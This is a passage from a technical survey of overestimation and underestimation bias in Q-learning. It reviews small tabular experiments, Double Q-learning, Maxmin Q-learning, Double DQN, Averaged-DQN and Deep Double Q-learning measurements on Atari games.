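Under the resulting theorem, the condition holds for all networks above some finite width, without a target network or replay buffer. The theorem assumes bounded weights, smooth activation functions and some regularisation of the earlier layers. Given the condition, convergence also requires shrinking step sizes. The theorem does not specify the required width, and it applies to an update that evaluates a given policy instead of taking a maximum. Too much regularisation also pulls the solution towards zero.

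Gallici and colleagues tested the method on Baird's counterexample, where layer normalisation with a little regularisation stabilised learning. Most of the improvement came from layer normalisation, and regularisation alone made little difference. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* reports that neural networks converged on Baird's problem in its experiments, so the problem is a weak test for deep learning. But layer normalisation alone was enough to stabilise learning in all the other tasks Gallici and colleagues tested. Their algorithm still takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so preventing divergence does not remove maximisation bias from its targets.

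*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) shows that, for two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, learning converges exponentially fast to a single solution if the network would approach its best fit to a fixed target quickly enough compared with how strongly the actual target responds to changes in the network. The result extends to off-policy soft Q-learning, which adds a reward for randomness in the policy and thereby replaces the maximum with a smooth version of it. The analysis assumes continuous time and exact averages over the data, so it does not yet cover finite networks that learn from samples.

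## Experiments on small problems with known answers

In a problem with a few states and known probabilities, a programmer can solve the Bellman optimality equation exactly for Q* and subtract it from the values an agent has learned. A positive difference is an overestimate, and a negative one is an underestimate. The programmer also controls the noise, the number of actions and the gaps between their values, so the source of an overestimate is easier to identify than in a video game.

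### A simulated robot

In the earliest of these experiments, Thrun and Schwartz knew only an upper limit on the true values, but the overestimation was large enough to detect anyway. They simulated a robot that had to reach a goal from any starting position without hitting an obstacle. The robot sensed the distance and direction of the goal and the obstacle, and chose among five movements. The reward was 1 for entering the goal region and −1 for a collision, so no true value could exceed 1.

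The experiments compared six function approximators: an instance-based method, which stores examples and fits local polynomials to them, and five neural networks with different kinds of units. The instance-based method worked best, followed closely by an ordinary sigmoid network and a network with radial basis hidden units and sigmoid outputs. A fourth approximator reached mediocre performance for a narrow range of discount factors, and the other two never did better than chance.

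Even the best method failed completely at γ = 0.98, the highest discount factor tested. According to Theorem 1, this failure is expected with five actions if the approximation errors exceed about 0.03. Thrun and Schwartz did not report the size of the errors, so the experiment supports the existence of a limit on the discount factor but does not test whether the theorem predicts its value correctly.

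The mediocre network had radial basis hidden units and linear outputs, and its learned values often exceeded the correct ones by 10 or more. At γ = 0.98, the recursion along a path turns errors of about 0.3 into an excess of 10. At γ = 0.9, the errors would have to be 1.7, which is larger than any true value, so feedback through shared parameters may also have contributed. The network with the same hidden units but sigmoid outputs, which cannot exceed a fixed limit, was among the three best.

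Thrun and Schwartz suggested five remedies. Three follow from the theory already described: approximators that store all their examples, TD(λ), and fixed costs per step instead of discounting. The fourth is to subtract the expected bias from each target as a "pseudo-cost", which requires knowing the size of the bias. The fifth is to make the approximator predict low values where data are sparse, for example by adding invented training examples with low targets. Their experiment gives some support only to storing all the examples, since the method that did so performed best.

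### How Double Q-learning works

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂. Each step has four parts:

1. The agent chooses an action a in state s, for instance from the average of the two tables, and observes the reward r and next state s′.
2. It picks one of the tables at random to update.
3. If it picked Q₁, it finds the action a* with the highest estimate in Q₁(s′,·).
4. It moves Q₁(s,a) towards r + γQ₂(s′,a*).

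If the agent picked Q₂, the tables swap roles. Suppose γ = 0.9, the reward is 0, and the next state has two actions, with estimates of 4 and 2 in Q₁ and 1 and 3 in Q₂. The target for Q₁ is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whereas Q-learning with Q₁ alone would use 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The method needs twice the memory but no more computation per step.

The double estimator's protection against a positive bias holds only approximately here, because each table bootstraps from the other.

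Van Hasselt proved that both tables converge to Q* with probability one. The conditions are similar to those for Q-learning, but every estimate in both tables must keep receiving updates. The proof writes the target for Q₁ as

r + γQ₁(s′,a*) + γ[Q₂(s′,a*) − Q₁(s′,a*)]

The first two terms are the ordinary Q-learning target, so it is enough to show that the two tables converge to each other, which makes the last term disappear. If the tables differ by at most D, their average targets differ by at most γD, and repeated updates shrink the difference to zero. This step requires that the choice of table not depend on the reward or next state just observed.

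### Roulette

In van Hasselt's roulette problem, the player has 170 different one-dollar bets and one action that ends the game with a reward of 0. Every bet returns the player to the same state, and almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. The best policy is to walk away, so Q* is 0 for walking away and −$0.053 for almost every bet. Van Hasselt set γ to 0.95 and updated all 171 actions in every trial.

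After 100,000 trials, Q-learning's estimates for the bets lay between $22.63 and $22.67 with a step size of 1/n for the nth update. With the slower-shrinking step size 1/n^0.8, they lay between $9.58 and $9.64. An agent acting on either set of estimates would never stop playing. Double Q-learning approached the true values much faster and without significant underestimation, which agrees with the theory that the double estimator has little negative bias when actions have nearly equal values.

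The narrow ranges show that the overestimation does not come from a few lucky bets. A one-dollar bet on a single number has a standard deviation of about $5.80, but averaging over 100,000 trials reduces this to about 2 cents, so noise in the rewards can then add only a few cents to the largest estimate. Most of the excess must be left over from wins in early trials, which paid a net $35 while the step size was close to 1.

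An error shared by all the actions shrinks by only a fraction 0.05α per trial, where α is the step size. If no new errors arose, about 55% of an initial error would remain after 100,000 trials with a step size of 1/n, compared with about 10% with 1/n^0.8. With 1/n, halving the remaining error would take about a million times as many trials.

### Better policies without better values

Van Hasselt's second problem is a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1. Any action in the goal square gives 5 and ends the episode. The shortest route takes four moves and a final action, for an average reward of 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.95, the optimal value of the starting square is about 0.36.

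Over 10,000 runs of 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning earned much more per step than Q-learning, but its estimate for the starting square was not much closer to 0.36 than Q-learning's. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) reports that, on the same grid, Q-learning's estimate was 14.4 too high and Double Q-learning's was 7.2 too low.

The positive errors probably do more damage because of the goal, whose value of 5 involves no maximum over later estimates and stays roughly correct. If the other squares appear to be worth 14, the agent prefers wandering around the grid to finishing. If they appear to be worth −7, the goal looks more attractive than it should. Thrun and Schwartz's path to a goal showed the same reversal. An average error is therefore of little use for judging the policy unless we know which states have the error and in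 which direction.

Van Hasselt's agents explored less in squares they had visited often. When they weren't exploring, they took the action with the highest estimate. Choosing actions this way helps Q-learning because the agent tries overestimated actions more often and so corrects their estimates. In preliminary tests, higher discount factors made Q-learning perform even worse but hardly affected Double Q-learning.

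### When overestimation helps exploration

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, use an even simpler problem. In the first state, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to a second state with many actions. Each of these ends the episode with a normally distributed reward of mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1, so going left is worse on average, whichever action follows.

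At first, Q-learning nevertheless went left far more often than right. The agent explored at random 10% of the time, so even with perfect estimates it would go left 5% of the time. With a constant step size of 0.1, Q-learning still went left about 5% more often than that in the long run. Double Q-learning was almost unaffected by the bias. The results are averages over 10,000 runs.

In this problem the noisy region is also the bad one. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when the noisy region is good. Its second state has eight equivalent actions, with rewards uniformly distributed within 1 of a mean μ. The agent should go left if μ is positive and right if it is negative. The results caption gives μ as +0.1 or −0.1, while the text gives +1 or −1. The smaller values fit the results better, because with μ = 1 no reward in the second state could be negative.

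With positive μ, Q-learning found the best policy fastest and Double Q-learning settled on a worse one. With negative μ, every method found the best policy, and Double Q-learning found it fastest. Overestimation attracts the agent to noisy regions, which helps when those regions are valuable and slows learning when they are not.

Lan and colleagues attribute Double Q-learning's failure to underestimation, and *ADDQ* cites the example to make the same point. The double estimator alone does not explain the underestimation, because it is unbiased when all eight actions are equally good. The underestimation probably also arose because the estimates started near zero, below the true value, and because an agent that receives a few bad rewards stops going left and so stops correcting its estimates.

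Lan and colleagues' own method, Maxmin Q-learning, makes the bias adjustable. It keeps N tables, takes the lowest of the N estimates for each action, and then uses the highest of these minimums in the target. Suppose the next state has eight equally good actions and every estimate has an independent error, uniformly distributed between −τ and τ. With γ = 1, their formula gives these biases in the target:

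| Number of tables N | Bias |
|---|---|
| 1 (Q-learning) | +0.78τ |
| 2 | +0.40τ |
| 4 | −0.06τ |
| 6 | −0.30τ |
| 8 | −0.44τ |

The table applies when adding Q-tables does not change τ. If the Q-tables split a fixed amount of data, τ grows in proportion to √N.

Noise can make learning unstable as well as biased. Lan and colleagues also added random rewards to Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. As the noise increased, both Q-learning and Double Q-learning became less stable than Maxmin Q-learning, even though Double Q-learning is designed to avoid the upward bias.

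### Overestimation is not optimism

Van Hasselt distinguishes overestimation bias from deliberately setting high starting estimates. An optimistic starting estimate affects actions that the agent has rarely tried, and experience normally lowers it. In roulette, the starting estimate of $0 was slightly optimistic, because every bet loses money on average. Learning raised the estimates to between $9 and $23, although the agent had tried every bet 100,000 times.

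Maximisation bias can encourage exploration, as in the problem with positive μ, but it favours actions with large errors, whether or not more information about them would be useful. Combining Double Q-learning with high starting values can create optimism about untested actions without taking the maximum of a single noisy table.

### How underestimation can trap an agent

*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that underestimation can persist too. Its example problem has two states and no randomness in the rewards or transitions. In the first state, staying gives a reward of 1.1 per step, and leaving gives 1 and leads to the second state. Both actions in the second state give 1 and keep the agent there. With γ = 0.99, the true values of the states are 110 and 100, so the agent should stay in the first state.

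As in Thrun and Schwartz's model, each new estimate equals its target plus a fresh random error, here uniform between −1 and 1. Ren and colleagues found that a slightly simplified version of Double Q-learning has three fixed points, which are values that an update leaves unchanged on average.

| Method | Value of first state | Value of second state | Chance of choosing to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
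| Exact values | 110 | 100 | 100% |
| Double Q-learning | 110 | 100 | 100% |
| Double Q-learning | 101.159 | 100 | 92.9% |
| Double Q-learning | 100.162 | 100 | 62.2% |
| Q-learning | 133.5 | 133.3 | 60% |

At the lowest fixed point, the first state's value is 100.162. The target for staying is then 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, and the target for leaving is 100. The gap of 0.26 is small compared with the errors, so the agent chooses to stay only 62.2% of the time. The average value of its choices is 0.622 × 100.26 + 0.378 × 100 = 100.162, which equals the first state's value. Wrongly choosing to leave so often keeps that value low, which keeps the gap small enough for the mistakes to continue.

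Double Q-learning's fixed points never exceed the optimal values. Each one equals the true value of a policy that chooses at random with the listed probability. A series of lucky errors can let the agent escape the lower fixed points, but nearly a third of 1,000 simulated runs with normally distributed errors still had not found the optimal solution after 200,000 updates.

Ren and colleagues did not settle whether ordinary Q-learning can also have several fixed points. In their model it cannot have more than one, for the same reason that Q-learning converges in a lookup table. Each update shrinks the largest difference between two sets of values to at most γ times its size, so two fixed points must be identical.

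Q-learning has a single fixed point here, but its values there are too high. The two equivalent actions in the second state add an average excess of 1/3 per update, which accumulates to 33.3. The same model explains the last row of the table. The first state's value is too high by only 23.5, so the advantage of staying shrinks from 10 to about 0.2, and Q-learning picks the wrong action about 40% of the time. Double Q-learning can get stuck at a similarly poor policy, but it also has a fixed point with the correct policy.

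### Step size, discount factor and reward noise

If the maximum turns noise into bias, reducing the noise should reduce overestimation even with the maximum in place. Wagenbach and Sabatelli tested this on van Hasselt's grid by replacing each reward in the target with a moving average of past rewards. Q-learning's error in the starting square changed from +14.4 to −1.4. Because the mean reward stayed the same and the target still used the maximum, this is fairly direct evidence that reward noise caused most of the overestimation.

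A constant step size of 0.05 was even more effective, with an error of only +0.1. A constant step size leaves a permanent bias, but that bias can be small. The step sizes it was compared with started at 1, which let the first lucky rewards enter the table in full, and then became too small to remove them quickly. Wagenbach and Sabatelli chose 0.05 because it gave the best results on this grid, so it may work less well elsewhere.

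Lowering the discount factor γ to 0.6 reduced the error to +1.25. A lower γ reduces how much bias accumulates, but it also changes the true values and sometimes the best policy.

In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 per step for at most 200 steps. A deep Q-network trained on this task with γ = 0.999 overestimated the value of the starting state by about 1,460; the true value was 181. Even an agent that balanced the pole forever would earn a discounted return of only 1,000. With γ = 0.97, the error fell to 3.5. The agent balanced the pole equally well with both settings, so the inflated values had done little visible harm to the policy.

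In *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias*, Chen, Schomaker and Wiering varied the learning rate of a neural network trained in mazes and used dynamic programming to compute the true value of the starting square. In a deterministic maze with 100 squares, this value was −3.28. With the highest learning rate, 0.005, the network's estimate was about 1.6 too high on average over ten runs. With 0.001 it was about 0.6 too high, and with a rate that fell during training it was correct. Rewards and transitions were fixed, so random outcomes could not have caused the overestimates, which Chen and colleagues attribute to approximation errors.

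With a learning rate of 0.001, all ten runs ended with an optimal episode despite the overestimates. Double Q-learning with two networks also overestimated at the lowest learning rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks may have become nearly identical, in which case one no longer provides an independent check on the other.

### Separating the errors of neural networks

A neural network's value estimates can be wrong because the network cannot represent the true values, because bootstrapping leads it to a poor solution, or because it has too little data. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) separated these causes in eight small problems, including grid worlds and simplified versions of Mountain Car and a pendulum.

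In the most controlled version, Fu and colleagues computed the exact target for every state and action and fitted a network to all of them, so there was no sampling noise. They compared the final estimates with Q* and with the same network's best fit when trained directly on Q*. Any gap between the final estimates and that best fit must come from bootstrapping.

Small networks learned much worse values than they could have represented, probably because a network must also fit all the intermediate targets on the way to the solution, as in Boyan and Moore's example. Large networks had much smaller errors. Fu and colleagues counted an experiment as divergent if the largest estimate grew to more than ten times its proper scale, which happened in only 0.9% of the experiments with function approximation.

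When the program had to learn from samples, more data gave better policies, and too many training steps per sample led to overfitting. Large networks still did better than small ones because their smaller approximation error outweighed the additional overfitting. Fu and colleagues also isolated the effects of changing targets and changing data distributions, and found that both had surprisingly little effect.

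The best distribution of training data depended on the setting. Broad coverage worked best with exact targets for all states. With limited samples from a replay buffer and a network with two layers of 64 units, weighting all state–action pairs equally achieved 25% of the optimal return, while weights that matched the current policy achieved 39%.

These experiments show that bootstrapping with a poor approximator causes errors even without random rewards. It is unclear how much of this error is overestimation, because Fu and colleagues measured the largest absolute error, which ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low.

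### What small problems cannot show

Researchers usually choose small problems in which they expect the bias to be large. Roulette has 170 almost equally good bets with very noisy payoffs, and the rewards in the three-by-three grid vary by 22 but average −1. Experiments on such problems can prove that an effect exists, but they cannot show how often ordinary tasks have similar noise and such small gaps between action values.

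Small problems also require little function approximation. Chen and colleagues used a network with 2,048 hidden units for a maze with 100 squares, and the agent could visit every square many times. An agent that learns from video images sees most screens only once and has to rely on what it learned from similar ones. The size and correlation of its errors then depend on the images, the network and the data, and a small table reproduces none of these.

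## Measurements in deep networks that play Atari games

Since Q* is unknown in Atari games, researchers compare a network's estimates with the rewards that its agent then collects.

### Comparing predictions with returns

In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (also titled *Deep Double Q-learning*), Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) paused training every 250,000 steps and let the agent play for 125,000 steps without learning. For each action the agent took, they compared the network's estimate with the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. They measured overestimation as the average estimate minus the average return.

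For example, suppose an episode has three steps with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. The returns from the three steps are 0.98, 0.99 and 1, which average 0.99. If the network's estimates are 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, their average is 1.2, so the measured overestimation is 0.21.

In 2015, Van Hasselt and colleagues tracked the average of the highest value estimate in each visited state during training and compared it with the average return of the trained agent. If the estimates were unbiased, the two averages would match at the end of training.

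Both methods measure overestimation relative to the policy the agent follows, not relative to Q*, so a poor policy can also widen the gap.

### What can distort the comparison

To measure a network's overestimation, its predicted values should be compared with the returns from its own greedy policy. Van Hasselt and colleagues instead used returns from the best policy saved during training. If play got worse towards the end of training, that policy earned more than the final network would have, so the gap between predictions and returns understates the final network's overestimation.

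Random actions during the test can also make the estimates look more inflated than they are, because they usually lower the agent's returns. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, so an agent that acts at random 5% of the time takes about five random actions within it. Nagarajan and colleagues reduced the share of random actions to 0.1% rather than to zero, because a fully greedy agent can get stuck. In Breakout, for instance, the player must press a particular button to launch the ball after losing a life, and an agent that always prefers another button would earn nothing more.

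Tests usually cut off an episode after 30 minutes of play, or 27,000 steps. Counting the rewards after that point as zero would make the returns just before the cut-off too low, so Nagarajan and colleagues added the network's estimate for the last state instead. This makes the measurement depend partly on the estimates it is supposed to check, but discounting limits the effect. The added estimate has a weight below 0.005 for all but the last 527 steps, which are less than 2% of a full-length episode. In 37 of the 57 games, no test episode reached the time limit.

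Reward scales are another source of confusion. The agents train on rewards clipped to the range from −1 to 1, so a reward of 1,000 points counts the same as a reward of 1. The measured returns must use the same clipped rewards. Game scores, by contrast, are undiscounted and use the original points, so an agent can improve its score without improving the quantity it learned to predict. To compare scores across games, researchers usually report

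(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A normalised score of 100% means human-level play. Overestimates have no such common scale, so an excess of 2 is serious in a game where the true values are around 1 but minor where they are around 30.

The average gap covers only the actions the agent took, so it does not show whether the network ranked them correctly against the alternatives. Positive errors in some states can also cancel negative errors in others.

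### Overestimation from noiseless data

The Atari games in the 2015 experiments were deterministic, so random rewards could not explain any overestimation. Van Hasselt and colleagues used a curve-fitting example to show that overestimation can occur without randomness. The state s is a number between −6 and 6, and all ten actions have the same true value in any given state. This value is sin(s) in one version and 2exp(−s²) in another.

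For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the true values at whole-number states, leaving out two neighbouring states: −5 and −4 for the first action, −4 and −3 for the second, and so on. Each polynomial was therefore least constrained in a different place. At almost every state, the highest of the ten curves was above the true value, although the data contained no noise and no target depended on another estimate.

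A sixth-degree polynomial could not match all its data points. A ninth-degree polynomial could, but it was less accurate between them, and the overestimation increased. A more flexible function can therefore worsen the bias when data are limited.

Choosing the action with one set of curves and taking its value from another brought the average error much closer to zero. The example depends on giving each action different data. In a deep network, the actions share layers, which probably makes their errors more similar and the bias smaller.

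### Changing only the target

Double DQN applies the idea behind Double Q-learning to a deep network without training a second one. The current network chooses the next action, and the target network supplies its value:

r + γQ(s′, argmax_a Q(s′,a;θ); θ⁻)

Here θ and θ⁻ are the parameters of the current network and the target network, and argmax_a picks the action with the highest value. Suppose the current network's estimates for the actions left and right are 5 and 4, while the target network's are 3 and 6. Ordinary DQN uses the target network's maximum, 6. Double DQN picks left, because the current network rates it higher, and uses the target network's estimate for left, 3.

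One of Double DQN's two networks is an old copy of the other, so they are not independent. Immediately after each copy, the two are identical and Double DQN is the same as Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore copied the network a third as often in a later, tuned version.

The main comparison between DQN and Double DQN changed only the target and kept all other settings the same, including those that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN. DQN overestimated values in all 49 games, by varying amounts. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns its policies earned.

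The most extreme cases were Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where DQN's estimates grew so much that the graphs needed a logarithmic scale. Its scores fell as the estimates rose. Learning was much more stable in both games with Double DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation, not just the general instability of off-policy learning with function approximation, caused the collapse. The experiment is evidence that taking the maximum contributed to the collapse, but feedback through shared parameters may still have amplified the initial bias.

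Across the 49 games, the median normalised score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%. The changes varied widely between games.

| Game | DQN | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 17% | 397% |
| Road Runner | 233% | 617% |
| Asterix | 70% | 180% |
| Zaxxon | 54% | 111% |
| Atlantis | 452% | 321% |
| Centipede | 63% | 21% |
| Chopper Command | 65% | 42% |
| Venture | 32% | 8% |

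Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games, lower in 18 and the same in one. The DQN scores came from earlier published experiments, so some of the smaller differences may come from chance variation between training runs. In Pong, DQN already played optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

In a deterministic game, an agent can also memorise a sequence of actions. To test for this, van Hasselt and colleagues started the agents from 100 positions that a human expert had reached in each game. DQN's median score was 47.5%, compared with 88.4% for Double DQN and 116.7% for the tuned version. Double DQN's higher scores therefore did not depend on familiar starting positions. The tuned version also explored less and shared one parameter between the action values, so its extra gain cannot be attributed to lower bias alone.

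### Reducing the noise but keeping the maximum

If errors in the estimates cause the bias, averaging several estimates before taking the maximum should reduce it. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) tested this by averaging the estimates of the last K saved networks and using the highest average in the target. Unlike Double DQN, this method uses the same averages to choose and evaluate the next action.

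They split the error in an estimate Q into three parts:

Q − Q* = (Q − y) + (y − ŷ) + (ŷ − Q*)

The target for the current network is y. The second target, ŷ, is what y would have been if the previous network had matched its own targets exactly. The first part is the current fitting error, the second is the effect of earlier fitting errors on the target, and the third is the error that would remain with perfect fitting. Overestimation arises in the second part, because taking the maximum tends to select actions with positive fitting errors.

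Anschel and colleagues calculated how fitting errors accumulate along a chain of states when the policy is fixed. If each fit adds an independent error with variance σ², the estimate in the first state has variance

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …)

For γ = 0.99 and a long chain, this variance is about 50σ², so the typical error is seven times that of a single fit. Training K networks side by side and averaging their estimates divides the variance by K. Averaging the last K networks reduces it further, because their targets already contain averages. With K = 2, an error one step ahead contributes 37.5% of its original variance, instead of the 50% it contributes with side-by-side training. This calculation assumes that errors in successive networks are independent. Each network starts from the previous one's parameters, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

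Anschel and colleagues then trained agents on three Atari games, with seven runs per setting. The table gives average scores after 120 million frames.

| Game | DQN | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 245 | 382 | 382 | not reported |
| Seaquest | 3,775 | 5,740 | 9,962 | 10,475 |
| Asterix | 196 | 6,960 | 8,008 | 8,365 |

As K increased, the value estimates fell, and scores rose or stayed the same. In Asterix, DQN ended up no better than an agent pressing buttons at random, which scores 210. The comparison with Double DQN listed a DQN score of 6,012 in the same game, probably because published DQN scores used the best policy found during training instead of the last one, a choice that can hide a later collapse.

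A grid with 400 squares made it possible to compare the estimates with exact values. The replay buffer contained every state and action, so missing data could not cause errors. Averaging more networks eventually reduced overestimation there too, and averaging past networks worked better than training several side by side.

These results agree with the theory that noise in the estimates causes the bias, but they do not show that lower bias alone improved the scores. Averaging also slows changes in the targets and reduces random changes in the policy, and either effect could improve play even if the average bias stayed the same.

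### When estimates exceed the possible maximum

In their 2018 study of the deadly triad, van Hasselt and colleagues used a cruder measure that does not require returns. With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, true values must lie between −100 and 100, so any estimate outside this range must be wrong. They call this soft divergence.

The study varied five settings:

- which networks chose and evaluated the next action
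- whether the target contained one, three or ten actual rewards before the first estimate
- the size of the network, from 64 to 512 units in the last hidden layer
- how strongly the replay buffer favoured transitions with large errors
- whether the updates corrected for this uneven sampling

This gave 336 combinations. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran each one three times on 57 games, for about 20 million frames per run.

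The four targets separate the effect of the maximum from the effect of using a target network:

| Target | Chooses the action | Supplies its value | Runs with impossible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | current network | current network | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | target network | current network | 33% |
| Target Q-learning (as in DQN) | target network | target network | below 33% |
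| Double Q-learning (as in Double DQN) | current network | target network | about 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning takes its values from the current network, as Q-learning does, but chooses the action with the target network. This change nearly halved the share of runs with impossible values, which is strong evidence that choosing and evaluating actions with the same errors contributes to extreme estimates. Taking values from a target network also helped, because an update then cannot immediately raise its own target.

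Contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, larger networks were less stable with Q-learning. The share of runs with impossible values rose from 53% for the smallest networks to 67% for larger ones. Network size made little difference with double Q-learning. Larger networks nevertheless achieved better scores, so the benefit of their extra capacity outweighed any harm from the extreme estimates.

Sampling transitions with large errors more often made the data differ more from what the current policy would produce. As this preference increased from its weakest to its strongest setting, the share of runs with impossible values rose from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Reducing maximisation bias with double Q-learning therefore did not remove the instability caused by off-policy data.

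The threshold of 100 misses most ordinary overestimation. An estimate of 90 for a state worth 5 would not count, but an estimate of −101 would. These percentages therefore measure how often learning produced extreme errors, not how large the usual bias was.

### Why the estimates came back down

Estimates often rose above a million and later fell back below 100. No run produced values too large for the computer to represent.

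Van Hasselt and colleagues compare this with their version of the two-state problem in which the estimates are w(1+u) and w(2+u). These estimates also rise steeply before returning to zero. At first u is 0, and w grows as it does without u.

The updates also change u. If the learner updates both states equally often, the average change in u is proportional to

w²[4γ − 3 − 2(1−γ)u]

For γ = 0.99, the bracket is 0.96 − 0.02u, so u rises towards 48, and it rises faster as w grows. Once u exceeds about 47.5, the updates start to shrink w, and both estimates return to zero. By then the second estimate is only about 2% larger than the first, so increasing w no longer widens the gap between the first estimate and its target enough to sustain the growth.

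A deep network has many more parameters that can weaken such a feedback loop. The Atari experiments show the same rise and fall but do not identify the mechanism in those networks. Changes in the data or the policy may also have contributed to the fall.

### Multi-step returns as a test

With a ten-step return, the target contains ten actual rewards and one estimate, which has a weight of γ¹⁰, or about 0.90. In the recursion along a path, using ten-step returns cut the accumulated bias from 6.6 to 0.63. If repeated bootstrapping inflates the values in Atari games, longer returns should reduce extreme estimates there too.

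Van Hasselt and colleagues found that, for all four targets, runs that used more steps were less likely to produce impossible values. With the Q-learning target, 94% of one-step runs produced them, compared with 21% of ten-step runs.

However, this does not isolate maximisation bias, because longer returns also weaken feedback through shared parameters, even when the target contains no maximum. They also introduce a separate error. The ten rewards taken from the replay buffer result from actions chosen by older policies, including random exploration. If those actions were worse than the current greedy choices, the target is too low, which can offset an overestimate without removing its cause.

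Ly, Dazeley and colleagues (2022) found in *Elastic Step DQN* that multi-step DQN can do worse than ordinary one-step DQN when its fixed number of steps is badly chosen. Their method varies the number of steps according to how similar the visited states are, and it reduced overestimation and outperformed fixed-length returns in several small control tasks. *The Effect of Multi-step Methods on Overestimation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Meng, 2020) studied multi-step returns as a way to reduce overestimation in tasks with continuous actions.

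### Training two value functions

Double DQN's second set of estimates is only an old copy of the first. Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether training two value functions, as the original Double Q-learning does, would reduce the remaining overestimation. In their method, Deep Double Q-learning, the target for the first function is

r + γQ(s′, argmax_a Q(s′,a;θ₁⁻); θ₂⁻)

When the first function learns, its target network chooses the action and the second function's target network evaluates it. The roles reverse when the second function learns. Using target networks for both steps keeps the targets fixed between copies, whereas in Double DQN the chosen action can change after every update.

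Nagarajan and colleagues tested one design in which the two functions share all hidden layers but have separate output layers, and another in which they are completely separate networks. Each function learns from its own random batches, but the two learn from largely the same data because they share a replay buffer and the learners draw each transition eight times on average. If each draw is equally likely to go to either function, a transition drawn eight times has less than a 1% chance of training only one of them.

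The experiments covered 57 games, with five runs per game. Unlike in the 2015 experiments, the simulator repeated the agent's previous action 25% of the time, whatever the agent chose, so the games were no longer deterministic.

Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points. Deep Double Q-learning with shared layers reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, usually by a small amount, and improved play in 47. Completely separate networks reduced the estimates much further and typically underestimated.

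This difference suggests that shared layers give the two functions similar errors, so one function often overvalues the action the other chose. Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the comparison is not exact, because the shared layers learn from twice as many transitions per update as each separate network does.

Deep Double Q-learning also updates its two functions once every eight steps, half as often as Double DQN. To check whether this explained the better scores, Nagarajan and colleagues trained Double DQN at the slower rate. Its performance hardly changed and remained below that of Deep Double Q-learning. When they instead doubled the update rate of Deep Double Q-learning, its overestimation stayed below Double DQN's, but its scores were generally worse.

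Giving each function its own replay buffer, with half the usual capacity, meant that no transition trained both, and this reduced overestimation further. Scores stayed about the same in most of the 11 games tested when the functions shared layers, but fell sharply when they used separate networks. Each function had only half as much data, and separate networks could not make up for this by learning common features.

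### Lower bias does not guarantee better play

Completely separate networks had the lowest estimates, but they did not always play best. The next table gives the average scores over the last three evaluations in Nagarajan and colleagues' experiments.

| Game | Double DQN | Two functions, shared layers | Two separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 99,211 |
| Name This Game | 5,810 | 7,619 | 14,972 |
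| Seaquest | 6,415 | 19,617 | 9,693 |
| Phoenix | 6,246 | 14,372 | 5,085 |
| Venture | 629 | 1,160 | 0 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,596 |

By this measure, the shared-layer design beat Double DQN in 48 games and lost to it in 8. The design with separate networks beat it in 35 and lost in 21. Both designs tied with Double DQN in Montezuma's Revenge.

Overestimation fell in 42 games and play improved in 47, so at least five games improved without a reduction in overestimation. One possible reason is that the network learned better features, since training each function can improve the layers they share. Another is that averaging the two functions to choose actions may produce a steadier policy.

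The 2018 study similarly found that runs with impossible values usually played worse, but that some Q-learning agents with estimates around 1,000 still played reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues infer that those networks had kept the action values roughly in the right order. The best agent in the study used the ordinary Q-learning target, which was the least stable target on average, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform sampling from the buffer.

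The average gap between estimates and returns is a poor measure of harm because uniform errors do not change an agent's choices. Researchers could test for harm more directly by restarting the game from the same position for each action, taking that action and then following the current policy. They could then compare the ranking of the resulting returns with the ranking of the network's estimates. Average overestimation still shows whether a method reduces bias, but how well the agent plays must be measured separately.

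### Larger action sets

Atari games have at most 18 actions. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, studied larger numbers of actions. They began with tabular Q-learning on a single state, to which every action returns. Rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, γ is 0.95, and every true value is 0. The table gives the highest estimate after 10,000 steps, averaged over 1,000 runs.

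| Number of actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +24.6 | −27.4 |
| 40 | +32.8 | −40.2 |
| 60 | +36.7 | −48.9 |
| 80 | +39.6 | −53.5 |

Q-learning's bias grew by about 60% when the number of actions rose from 20 to 80. The formula for normal errors predicts growth of only about 30% if the noise in each estimate stays the same. But the number of steps was fixed, so with more actions, each action received fewer updates and its estimate was noisier.

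The double estimator is unbiased when all actions are equally good, so Double Q-learning's negative bias probably comes partly from exploration, as in the example by Lan and colleagues. The agent rarely returns to actions with low estimates, so it can leave more of those estimates uncorrected when it has more actions to choose from.

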